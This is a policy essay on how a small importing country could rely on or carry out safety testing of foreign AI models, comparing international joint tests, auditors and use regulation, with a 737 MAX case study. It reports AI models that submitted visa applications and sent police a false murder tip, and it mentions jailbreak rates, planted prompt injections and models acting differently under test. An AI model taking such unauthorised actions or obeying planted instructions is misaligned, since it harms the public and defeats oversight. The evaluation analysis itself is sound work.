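Reviewers can also inherit the developer's judgements. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nothing compels them to disclose that these are decisions. Suppose a developer counts a biology answer as dangerous only if it contains a complete recipe. Velland could write all its own questions but still adopt that definition, and so pass a model that gives out the recipe over four answers. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy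 of such choices so that regulators can at least see them.

Who picks the reviewer also matters. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) overstates the problem when it says that safety claims about AI still rely "entirely" on the companies' own evaluations or on assessors they select, since no developer selected the British institute. But the institute still needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased closed model.

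Two reviews can never be fully independent when only the developer holds the training records, but they can be independent enough that the second team would probably notice if the first were wrong. Velland's testers would be more likely to notice if they wrote their questions and decided what counts as a failure before reading the American report. Even then, both teams could be misled if the model behaves differently under test.

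### Risks that only the importing state will test for

The argument from local risks is the strongest of the four, though it justifies the least testing. No American official is likely to check whether a model confuses two Vellish medicines.

Local testers can also turn a general finding into advice. A minister told the Lords that after the British institute tested Mythos, it worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to tell British companies and regulators how to protect themselves. An American tester could have published the same result but would have had no duty to warn British companies.

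The Commission plans something similar for Europe's critical infrastructure. Its cybersecurity agency and research centre are due to set up a secure platform by the end of 2026, where operators can test AI cyber tools on simulated copies of their systems. Participants will arrange their own access to the models, pay their own costs and be responsible for their testing methods. The Commission keeps this separate from checking whether a model complies with the EU's AI Act, so an operator can learn whether a tool is suitable without judging the whole model.

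The claim that no foreign regulator will test for local risks is too broad. A developer with millions of Japanese customers has good reason to test in Japanese, and Austria can use much of what Germany learns. Velland cannot count on either kind of help, so it needs local testing more than Japan or Austria does. It can do this testing because it has nurses who speak Vellish. This is not a reason for Velland to repeat American tests for biological weapons, since the results would probably be similar in any country.

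### Whether a state must test in order to rely

People often rely on experts whose work they cannot check. A patient who knows nothing about surgery can still look at the surgeon's licence and the hospital's record. Velland could likewise ask whether the American authority publishes its methods, whether it has ever reported something its government disliked, and whether other testers later found faults it had missed. It could learn all this without testing any models itself, but only if someone competent outside the United States had done some checking. The fourth argument therefore shows only that some importing states need to test.

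A state with no testers has a problem when the experts disagree. *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance*, by the British industry body techUK, describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in February 2026. Anthropic said current systems were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and the American government disagreed. According to techUK, the American military had no independent way to evaluate the system. An ally without testers that wanted to buy it would have had to choose between the developer's view and the American government's.

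Repeating a few of an authority's tests can show whether it is careless. Suppose the Americans publish 1,000 test results and Velland repeats 20 of them, chosen at random. If 10% of the published results are wrong, Velland has about an 88% chance of picking at least one wrong result. If only 1% are wrong, the chance falls to about 18%. So a small sample will usually expose sloppy work but not occasional mistakes, and Velland cannot learn from it that the Americans never ran an important test. Velland needs people who know which tests should have been run to notice that kind of omission.

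### The danger of false assurance

The main objection to national assessment is that a weak review could do more harm than no review. If Velland's ministry announces that it has assessed a model and found no serious problems, hospitals may stop doing checks they would otherwise have continued, and the developer can use the announcement in its advertising.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious fault. A strong team would find such a fault 80% of the time, a weak team would find it 20% of the time, and neither raises false alarms. If the strong team finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls to about 2%, but if the weak team finds nothing, it falls only to about 8%. The two reports might be word for word the same. A minister who reads the weak team's report as if the strong team had written it will think a fault is almost four times less likely than it is.

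Even strong teams have reason for caution. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the British institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. Stan (2026), in *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*, reports that Britain's AI minister said testing is not enough and countries must also build up their defences.

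Supporters of national assessment can reply that an authority doesn't have to declare a model safe. It can limit itself to specific claims. Velland might report that its nurses asked 600 questions about medicines in Vellish, that the model gave a dangerous answer to nine of them, and that nobody tested it for cyber or biological misuse. The British institute already declines to certify anything as safe. The Commission says its planned evaluation capacity will not be a conformity assessment body, meaning it will supply evidence about models without certifying that they meet the law.

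The reply is convincing for findings that a model can do something, such as Mythos's ability to find vulnerabilities, because one good demonstration is enough. When an evaluation finds no problem, the reply depends on people reading the evaluation's limits, which politicians often leave out. When Sunak announced the British institute, he told the public to have "peace of mind" about the protections Britain was developing. The institute's founding paper, published a few days later, was much more cautious about what evaluations could establish.

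Velland could make its limits harder to ignore by publishing how often its testers find deliberately planted faults. A hospital could then see that the nurses catch nine in ten planted dosing errors. If Velland's two biologists caught only one in ten planted weapons risks, the ministry would do better to leave that subject out of its report and cite somebody else's tests.

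## The case for shared testing, and for regulating local use instead

Supporters of shared testing want importing states to divide the tests among themselves and share the results. Two biologists are too few to test a model for weapons risk, but ten countries with two each would have twenty. Velland would then neither take the American findings on trust nor try to repeat them alone. Supporters of regulating local use would have Velland leave testing to others and control what its own hospitals, banks and ministries do with the model.

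### How medicines regulators divide one review

The medicines regulators of Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and Britain already share reviews through the Access Consortium. Each can review a new drug by itself, but none has a market as large as the American or European one. A company can apply to two or more of them at once with largely the same file, which has separate parts on manufacturing, laboratory and animal studies, and clinical trials.

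One agency might assess the manufacturing and another the trials, and the others comment on each assessment. The agencies send the company a joint list of questions, and then each country decides under its own law. In 2018, Australia and Canada became the first to approve a new drug this way, the prostate cancer treatment apalutamide.

Suppose a file has three parts, and each takes 1,000 hours to assess and 200 hours to check. Three agencies working separately would spend 9,000 hours. If each assesses one part and checks the other two, they would spend 4,200 hours in total, 3,000 on assessment and 1,200 on checking. Every part still gets three readers, although two of them read less closely.

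The consortium works partly because companies must apply before selling a new drug in these countries, so the agencies get the evidence. Most countries have no such requirement for releasing an AI model. The five agencies were also competent before they began sharing, and worked to similar scientific guidelines, whereas AI testers are still writing their guidelines.

### The international network's joint tests

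The nearest equivalent for AI is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. Britain's technology department, DSIT, gave the basic argument for the network in December 2025, saying that governments need a global approach to evaluating advanced AI because it is a global product.

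The network has published reports on three joint tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses them to record what each member did.

| Test | Models | Subject | Languages | Members that ran models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Three standard benchmarks | 14, in one benchmark | United States, Britain, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in the language tests | Safeguards against harmful requests; cyber security | 10 | Singapore, Britain, Japan, Australia |
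| July 2025 | Unnamed open and closed models | AI agents: fraud, leaks of private information, hacking | 9 | Singapore, Britain, France, South Korea, Australia, the EU's AI Office |

For the February 2025 language tests, the institutes translated about 700 English prompts into nine other languages. The prompts covered subjects such as violent crime, privacy and tricking a model into ignoring its instructions. Singapore ran them in every language. Another AI model graded the answers, and then native speakers in the member institutes graded them too. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results.

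The native speakers noticed things that an English-speaking team would probably have missed. In Kiswahili, Malay and several other languages, the models sometimes warned the user and then gave part of the harmful instructions. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, they tended not to refuse directly, which Vij and colleagues put down to politeness in those cultures. A tester who counted only flat refusals could have marked a safe answer as a failure.

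The July 2025 test covered agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. An agent passed if it refused a malicious task, ignored a harmful instruction planted in a file, or handled a vague request safely, for instance by asking what the user meant. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an average pass rate of about 46% for a larger closed model and 23% for a smaller open one. The test used only 156 tasks per language and ran them once, so a difference of two percentage points between languages is about three tasks.

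People disagreed about what should count as a pass. For example, whether it is safe for an agent to send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name may depend on a country's privacy law. Countries can therefore share the transcripts of a test but may still need to grade some of them separately.

### What the testers varied

If a model's score changes whenever a different institute runs the test, countries can make little use of one another's results. Several members therefore varied the set-up to see whether the scores changed. In February, Japan and Australia reran the tests in Japanese and Mandarin on their own systems. In July, France tried a different model and rewrote the AI grader's instructions, because under the original ones the grader had to judge whether a task was malicious, which the testers already knew.

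In its tests, South Korea varied the model's size and its temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. Temperature made no significant difference. Larger models were generally safer, with one exception on fraud that the testers could not explain, though they suspected that the AI grader might have mislabelled some answers.

For the hacking tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office first ran the same two models on the same tasks with the same settings, then each changed different settings. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Changing the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect, and a higher temperature hurt only one model's performance. Doubling the token allowance (a cap on how much text a model could process) hardly helped, even though one model had run out of tokens on about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder benchmark.

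This is encouraging for pooling, because it suggests that two institutes can differ in some settings and still get comparable results. But the evidence comes from two models, and Seah and colleagues were studying methods rather than judging any product. The models the network has named were already public when it tested them. By October 2026 it had not published a joint assessment of a new frontier model, which is what Velland would most want from it.

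### What the network agreed in 2026

In February 2026 the members announced some points of consensus, listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Testers should state their aims before they begin, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, report how uncertain the results are, and consider different languages and cultures. The members did not settle how much to publish when a test could help criminals, or how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it.

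The network published its first best-practice guide in July, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside testers who use existing tests and let software grade the answers. It recommends checking a sample of the automated grades against human ones. It also recommends working to get the model's best performance, because a poor prompt can make a capable model look harmless.

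The guide is narrower than the network's own joint tests. It leaves out attempts to break safeguards, most questions about agents, how a model tends to behave, and how to interpret results. Velland could use the guide to measure how well a model answers science questions, but would need other methods to test whether a determined user could get dangerous instructions from the model.

The French institute published advice that suits a small country better. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises it as working out which decision the test will inform and which results would change that decision, then starting with a light test and going deeper only if it finds something.

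Some people want much more than shared methods. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which a Beijing institute co-led with researchers from Renmin University and Cambridge, assessed 24 countries from public information. Most had the institutions they needed but were weaker at technical evaluation and verification. The report calls for countries to coordinate their evaluations so that others can compare and review the evidence. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposed that the network grow into an international agency with inspectors, backed by a rule that only countries meeting its safeguards could import the most advanced chips. That would give countries that test together real power over developers, but it would require an agreement that goes far beyond any the members have made.

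### Whether a pool makes the same mistake together

If every member uses the same questions and grader, a report signed by ten governments may contain only one review. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each joint test also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the answers. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any of the three joint tests. In July 2025 Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and graded the results by its own framework.

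The AI graders were also least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Across languages and grading models, their grades differed from people's on 15% to 41% of the agent tasks and were usually more lenient. In one case, an AI grader rated moving money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Kiswahili speakers could notice such errors in their own language, but Kenya did not control the grader. No Indian institute took part, although Telugu and Hindi are Indian languages.

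Supporters of pooling can reply that the joint tests revealed these errors, because people in several countries graded the answers separately and compared their grades with the software's. An institute working alone in English would have been less likely to notice them. The records also don't show that anyone shut Kenya out, since Adan and colleagues say that Kenya and Canada may have agreed to specialise.

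The reply is good, but it supports a particular kind of pool. Adan and colleagues want each participant to have its own access to the model, lead at least one part of the test, including its grading, and be free to publish separately. This would cost more and make the results harder to compare. A cheaper compromise would be to divide most of the work but give a random tenth of it to two teams that don't see each other's grades. If the teams often disagreed, the members would know not to trust the other nine-tenths.

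A pool of countries can also depend on a single source of access. If Velland and nine other countries had relied on Britain's institute to test closed models before release, all ten would have lost their early results when the White House asked American developers to hold models back from Britain in September. Spreading access among several members would help if a government singled out one institute, but not if the developers refused everyone, because no one else can provide access to a closed model.

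The United States is also in the network, and NIST (2026) said the American testing centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in its discussions. Other members presumably promote their own. Shared testing is more useful to importing countries if members can examine the home regulator's work as well as the model. Aviation authorities did this when they jointly reviewed the certification of the 737 MAX.

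### Accredited private auditors

Countries could also share a review by relying on the same private auditor. Investors in many countries read the same audited accounts of an American company without each sending an accountant. Brundage and colleagues want similar audits for frontier AI, in which auditors see confidential information and publish conclusions outsiders can use.

The auditors would examine the whole company as well as its models, because a company might use a more dangerous model internally than the ones it releases. They would look at misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

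Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much an audit can establish. Level 1, which they recommend as a baseline for all frontier AI, reflects the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At level 2, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, the auditor sees more confidential material, relies less on the company's claims and examines the company more broadly. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, the auditor could rule out deception by the company about anything important.

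These levels would help Velland's health minister, who could otherwise mistake a level 1 audit for proof that nobody had hidden anything. The auditors' conclusions would also expire when the facts behind them changed. For example, if the developer updated the model after an audit in March, the March certificate might not apply to the model that callers reach in June.

An auditor that depends on a developer for its income has a reason to go easy on it. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors, standard contract terms so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient one, and research into other ways of paying auditors. They also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, the American body that inspects the auditors of listed companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and a government would have final approval of its standards.

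For an importing state, it matters a lot which government that is. If it is the American one, Velland is again relying on the home regulator, with an auditor in between. Velland would also usually see only a shortened public report, because the full version would go to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. A group of importing states could ask for the full report as a condition of buying the model, or accredit auditors jointly. Brundage and colleagues already want governments to require audits in procurement, especially for health and defence. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, but this doesn't settle what the evaluators will do with that access.

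### Regulating the use instead of the model

Velland's health ministry has more power over the advice line than over the model behind it. It pays for the line, can shut it down and employs the nurses. Supporters of regulating local use would start from these powers. The ministry could put safety conditions in the contract, health inspectors could apply the rules they already apply to medical advice, and testers could examine the finished service.

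The finished service behaves differently from the model alone because it also has instructions from the ministry, a database of Vellish medicines, filters on what it can say, and a nurse who takes over difficult calls. The filters might catch the model's mistakes, and errors in the database might cause new ones.

Singapore has done some of the most useful work on this. Its AI Safety Institute answered the network's open question about testing whole systems with a guide that UK AISI summarises. Velland could follow its steps like this:

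1. Identify the risks that matter for this service, such as a wrong dose or a missed emergency.
2. Build a realistic test environment, with the real database and the real procedure for handing a call to a nurse.
3. Collect test questions that resemble actual calls, including ones from people who are frightened or who mix Vellish with English.
4. Measure both the result and how the system reached it, since a correct answer based on the wrong patient's record was only luck.
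5. Combine fixed rules, AI graders and people. A rule can check that the service never states a dose, and a nurse can judge whether its advice was sensible.

The right measure also depends on what the service is for. Singapore's starter kit for testing AI applications, which NAAIMES cites, distinguishes between recall (the share of relevant cases a system finds) and precision (the share of its alerts that are correct). Suppose 50 of 1,000 callers have an emergency. With one setting, the advice line sends 100 callers to a nurse, including 48 of the emergencies, so recall is 96% and precision is 48%. With a stricter setting, it sends 40 callers, including 38 of the emergencies, so recall falls to 76% and precision rises to 95%. A hiring service might prefer the stricter setting, but on the advice line it would mean missing 12 emergencies instead of 2. Velland could not choose between these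 settings using only an American test of the bare model.

Singapore also has evidence that local tests find local problems. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) reports that participants in the country's red-teaming challenge got past models' safeguards more often in regional languages than in English.

### Secure supply is a separate problem

In *Import Imperatives*, Anton Leicht also wants governments to use contracts, but his aim is for countries that cannot build frontier models to import them on reliable terms. He considers ordinary subscriptions and programming interfaces too unreliable, because young companies keep changing their prices and products and customers usually can't enforce the conditions of access.

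Leicht describes three risks of increasing severity. A supplier might raise its prices or offer a weaker model, so buyers should be able to switch. The supplier might restrict supply to use the computing power for something else, so a country should spread its purchases over data centres in different places. Or it might cut the country off altogether. Leicht thinks nobody can avoid that risk entirely, but a country could keep some secure computing power of its own for national security and help an ally maintain a less capable model as a fallback.

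None of this shows that a model is safe. Velland could have a guaranteed ten-year supply of a model that gives dangerous medical advice, or lose access to a very safe one next week. Leicht is writing about how to get the best AI, whereas a safety assessor might sometimes advise a country to use less of it.

The contract can serve both aims. Leicht wants countries to own the software around the model so that they can change suppliers, and owning it would also let Velland drop a model after a bad safety finding. The ministry could also ask for notice before the developer changes the model, although Leicht does not propose this safety term. He warns that governments sometimes burden foreign AI with regulation to protect weaker domestic companies, which applies to local rules too. If Velland ever has an AI company of its own, it should give that company's model the same test as foreign ones.

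### What application tests miss

A model can pass an assessment as a medical adviser and still be able to help someone make a biological weapon. The nurses won't ask it for such help, and the callers probably won't either. But anyone in Velland with a phone may be able to use the same model outside the advice line, where the ministry's filters and contract don't apply.

Supporters of local regulation can reply that Velland could not have prevented much of this harm. If a criminal in another country uses a model to attack Velland's hospitals, it makes no difference whether Velland approved the model. Only the developer, its home regulator or the country where the criminal lives could stop the attack at its source, so Velland would do more good by protecting the hospitals than by assessing the model.

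The reply works for attacks from abroad, but it is weaker when the danger in the model reaches the approved service itself. Suppose the advice line can read patient records, and the model follows a malicious instruction hidden in one of them. Testers who asked only about medicines would not find the fault. They would also be unlikely to find behaviour triggered by a rare phrase, however many ordinary questions they asked.

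A reasonable test can miss even common kinds of mistake. If Velland's nurses ask 600 representative questions and get no dangerous answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.5%, because at that rate there would be roughly a 5% chance of seeing none in 600. On a line that takes 2,000 one-question calls a day, that rate would mean about ten dangerous answers daily.

Local rules can still limit the damage from faults that nobody has found. A hidden fault can do less harm if the advice line can read only the caller's own record, cannot change a prescription and passes every question about doses to a nurse. Velland can impose those limits without knowing what is wrong with the model. It can't impose them when people use the model directly at home, so to protect those people it still depends on somebody having tested the model itself.

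## Whether the home regulator does the work that others rely on

For most importing states, the home regulator is the body most likely to have tested the model itself. If it has not tested the model properly, a country without experts may not find out until something goes wrong. That happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. Authorities around the world accepted the American certificate, although the FAA had never properly assessed a function that could push the aircraft's nose towards the ground.

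### How MCAS failed

The 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its new engines changed how it handled, and in tight turns at high speed it might not have met the FAA's rules without added software. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. During flight testing, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds because the aircraft's handling was unacceptable near a stall (the point at which the wings lose lift).

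MCAS relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed it down. The pilots could correct this with a switch, but MCAS repeated the command five seconds after they released it, according to the FAA's (2020) review of the aircraft. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, regardless of its position. After several commands, the pilots could no longer raise the nose by pulling on the control column.

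On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta. The plane had a replacement sensor that a repairer had calibrated wrongly. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after taking off from Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Between the crashes, the FAA ordered crews to use a revised emergency procedure and told Boeing to work on the software, but it let the aircraft keep flying. There was some reason to think pilots could cope. According to Hart's (2019) testimony to the US Senate, *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*, a different crew had handled the same failure on the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, once flight data and wreckage pointed to a link between the crashes.

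### How the FAA had certified the aircraft

Boeing applied in 2012 to amend the existing 737 certificate to cover the MAX, and the FAA approved the amendment in March 2017. Under the rule for changed products, a manufacturer must show that the parts it has changed, and the areas those changes affect, meet the applicable requirements. It does not have to recertify the rest of the aircraft. The MAX therefore had to meet some requirements from 1967, some from 2012 and some from the years between. The rule saves a lot of repeated work, but it did not require anyone to analyse how the changes would interact across the whole aircraft.

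The FAA also left much of the checking to Boeing. Most aviation regulators let selected employees of a manufacturer make findings on the regulator's behalf, because this gives them specialists they could not easily hire. For the MAX, the FAA first let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the certification plans and delegated more as the project went on. It initially kept responsibility for the safety documents on MCAS, but later delegated those too.

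Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that supervised it had 45. Only 24 of those 45 were engineers, and they had five Boeing airliner programmes to cover. These figures come from *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which the FAA set up after the second crash.

### What ten aviation authorities found

The FAA invited nine other aviation authorities to join the inquiry, from Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. NASA also took part. Christopher Hart, a former head of the American accident investigation board, chaired the team and took no pay from the FAA. Hart told the senators that no aviation regulator had previously volunteered for an international peer review of its certification process and then published the result.

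The team met in Seattle three times in 2019, for four weeks in total. It split into seven groups, heard briefings from Boeing and the FAA, and spent two weeks reviewing the certification documents that Boeing held. The FAA excluded from the team any of its own staff who had worked on the MAX.

The inquiry covered only the flight control system, and it had no say in when the MAX could fly again. The FAA did not ask for consensus, and nobody measured how many members supported each recommendation. The team couldn't see what Boeing had told FAA staff in some of the briefings on MCAS, so its findings are stronger on what the documents contained than on what individual officials knew.

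Many of the documents were revisions of papers for the previous 737, so the explanation of what MCAS did, what data it used and how far it could move the stabiliser was scattered among several of them. Boeing did not update some of these documents when it extended MCAS to low speeds. The description of MCAS was removed from the draft pilot manual during certification, so the FAA board that decides on pilot training did not fully understand the function either. Different FAA groups each received only part of the information, and the safety analysis reached the agency too late to influence the design.

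The team thought the FAA should have treated MCAS as novel, because it used the stabiliser in a way that the regulations had never anticipated. If the technical staff had known the details, they would probably have demanded a separate paper on it, which would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' controls. Any arrangement that saves close review for novel features, including the one between the FAA and EASA, has this weakness, because the reviewer usually relies on the manufacturer to find out that a feature is novel.

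The team objected that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge what Boeing's employees were doing on its behalf. It did not object to delegation itself. It also found signs that those employees were under undue pressure, and that Boeing's internal procedures made it harder for them to talk directly to FAA engineers. The team believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. Nobody can prove that, but it is plausible, since the FAA demanded a safer design as soon as it looked closely.

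The team's covering letter concluded that "compliance with every applicable regulation and standard does not necessarily ensure safety". For example, FAA guidance tells test pilots to allow about one second to recognise a fault and three more to react, and manufacturers seem to have assumed that ordinary pilots would respond as fast. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second. In four seconds it would move it 1.08 degrees, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome, but in nine seconds it would move it 2.43 degrees. The team found no studies that supported the four-second figure, and several in which pilots took much longer.

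Not every importing state should have certified the MAX for itself. The same letter put the worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and a country without test pilots was unlikely to improve on that rate by itself. But those countries could have asked the FAA which of its own engineers had examined the new flight control software, and an honest answer would have worried them.

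### What the United States changed

The FAA made Boeing correct the faults in MCAS before it would let the MAX fly again.

| Fault | Correction |
|---|---|
| One faulty sensor could trigger MCAS | The software uses both of the aircraft's sensors |
| MCAS repeated its command for as long as the false reading lasted | It can act only once each time the sensors detect a high angle |
| Repeated commands could overpower the pilots | MCAS stops while the pilots still have enough control |
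| A warning that the sensors disagreed worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display | The warning works on every MAX |

This time the FAA delegated none of the findings on MCAS. By August 2020, more than 40 of its staff had spent over 60,000 hours on the review. They did only about 50 hours of flight and simulator tests themselves, but they analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's tests. A regulator can make its own findings while relying on the manufacturer for most of the testing, as long as it knows what to look for in the results.

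Congress changed the law in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can alter an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilots. The FAA must approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and the law bars their managers from interfering. For critical design features, the FAA must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates anything.

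The FAA wrote its 2020 account of the Boeing 737 MAX for the public and for every country that registers the aircraft. It explained the faults, the evidence and its reasoning. Foreign authorities were reviewing the same Boeing data at the time. A regulator that has failed badly can recover some trust this way.

### What the United States tests

Importing states could rely on an American AI regulator as they rely on the FAA only if it applied comparable rules, made decisions with legal force, had proven competence, and warned them about later problems. The United States has some of the competence but little of the rest.

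CAISSI, until recently called CAISI, has produced findings that other countries could use. In September 2025, it published a comparison of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones. When its testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. A health ministry in Velland could learn from these results, but it might also consider that the centre chose to publish unfavourable findings about a foreign competitor.

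The centre has since stopped publishing. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described a reported instruction that the centre publish nothing more on what leading models can do. Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and the centre was still not publishing its research in November.

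The centre is also small and unsettled. ABC News puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lasted a few days in April and the next a few months, and the head of its parent agency has filled in since. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would go to work for two of the president's advisers. A closer connection to the White House could bring the centre more money and attention, as some people expect, but officials could also soften its findings to please the industry, as others worry.

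An executive order of June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a second system of testing, which covers cyber capabilities. It works in this order:

1. Several agencies develop a classified set of tests and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer that chooses to take part asks the government whether its new model meets that threshold.
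3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which does electronic spying and protects government networks, makes the decision.
4. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

The label "covered frontier model" means that a model's cyber capabilities are strong enough for the government to want an early look, not that the model has passed a safety test. The order also rules out using this process to require a licence or any other approval before release. So when the 30 days end, the developer can release the model whatever the testers think, and there is no decision for Velland to recognise.

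Outsiders cannot judge the tests either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch its mistakes. It recommends that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as separate assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. This would improve the decision, but it might do little for foreign readers because the assessors would work for the American government under its secrecy rules.

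Even the unclassified rules have been hard to get. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the government had finished the voluntary framework in August but had not released it. The administration later refused to give key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without the text, Velland cannot compare the American rules with its own.

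A third arrangement covers the companies rather than their models. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed voluntary commitments on 29 September. The commitments concern internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Foreign governments might one day be able to read the audits. But by early November, the administration had not explained how it would check that the companies were keeping their promises.

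Congress could give American testing more force. In August, a committee had yet to work through the text of a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one congressman wanted to add rules on keeping models contained.

But a compulsory test need not produce a certificate. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines an OpenAI plan that would require CAISSI to evaluate models before release. CAISSI could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. An understaffed centre would miss many deadlines. Khan also points out that there is no agreed way to measure some of the risks the plan covers, such as loss of control over a model.

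### Incident reports and state laws

In October 2026, a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told all AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to repair the harm, and said that this was "not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). It was responding to incidents in which an Anthropic model submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website and an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

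This resembles the duty to report faults in aircraft, but it has large gaps. The task force named no penalty for companies that stay silent. It told Anthropic to help the affected organisations and "any harmed Americans", but its statement did not mention people in other countries. Velland would benefit if Anthropic told the public everything, as the task force also demanded, but nobody has a duty to contact Velland. Companies also can't report incidents they haven't noticed. The first of the visa applications dated from May, but Anthropic did not discover the incidents until late September.

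The task force is also very new, having adopted its charter only in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) noted that the government's civilian cyber security agency had no visible part in the project. That agency would be a natural choice to handle reports of models breaking into computers. The task force seems to want to encourage honesty as well as demand it. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says it has urged regulators to limit the liability of companies that report serious incidents. Aviation authorities have long made similar offers to pilots, because people hide mistakes when they expect punishment.

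The states have the clearest legal powers. California's SB 53 is in force, and large developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have written similar laws. The Californian law requires a developer to publish and follow its own safety framework. If the developer says it will test for biological misuse and doesn't, the state can take it to court. The state does not examine the model or decide whether the framework is good enough, so a developer with a weak framework could comply fully, much as Boeing could satisfy a weak assumption about pilots.

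Foreign officials can read these frameworks to help them see what a developer has promised, but the frameworks are still only the developer's evidence, with a legal penalty for departing from it. They also may not last, because a draft federal law from June, described by the American law firm Pillsbury (2026), would temporarily override some state laws on AI. If Congress passed such a law before a federal system was ready, importing countries would lose the only part of American oversight that has clear penalties.

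### What China reviews

China has something that looks more like a certificate. Since August 2023, companies have had to do a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before offering the mainland public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. A company applies through the regulator's provincial office, which can test the service before sending the file to Beijing. The regulator publishes the names of services that have completed the process, of which there were 302 by the end of 2024.

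Unlike American testers, the regulator can also require a company to explain where its training data came from and how its algorithm works, and it can suspend the service. A Chinese developer therefore has a strong reason to cooperate, as an aircraft manufacturer does.

However, most of the review covers questions that Velland did not ask. Technical guidance from 2024 lists 31 risks, beginning with threats to state power and other breaches of "core socialist values". It also covers discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of privacy and other rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks, and at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

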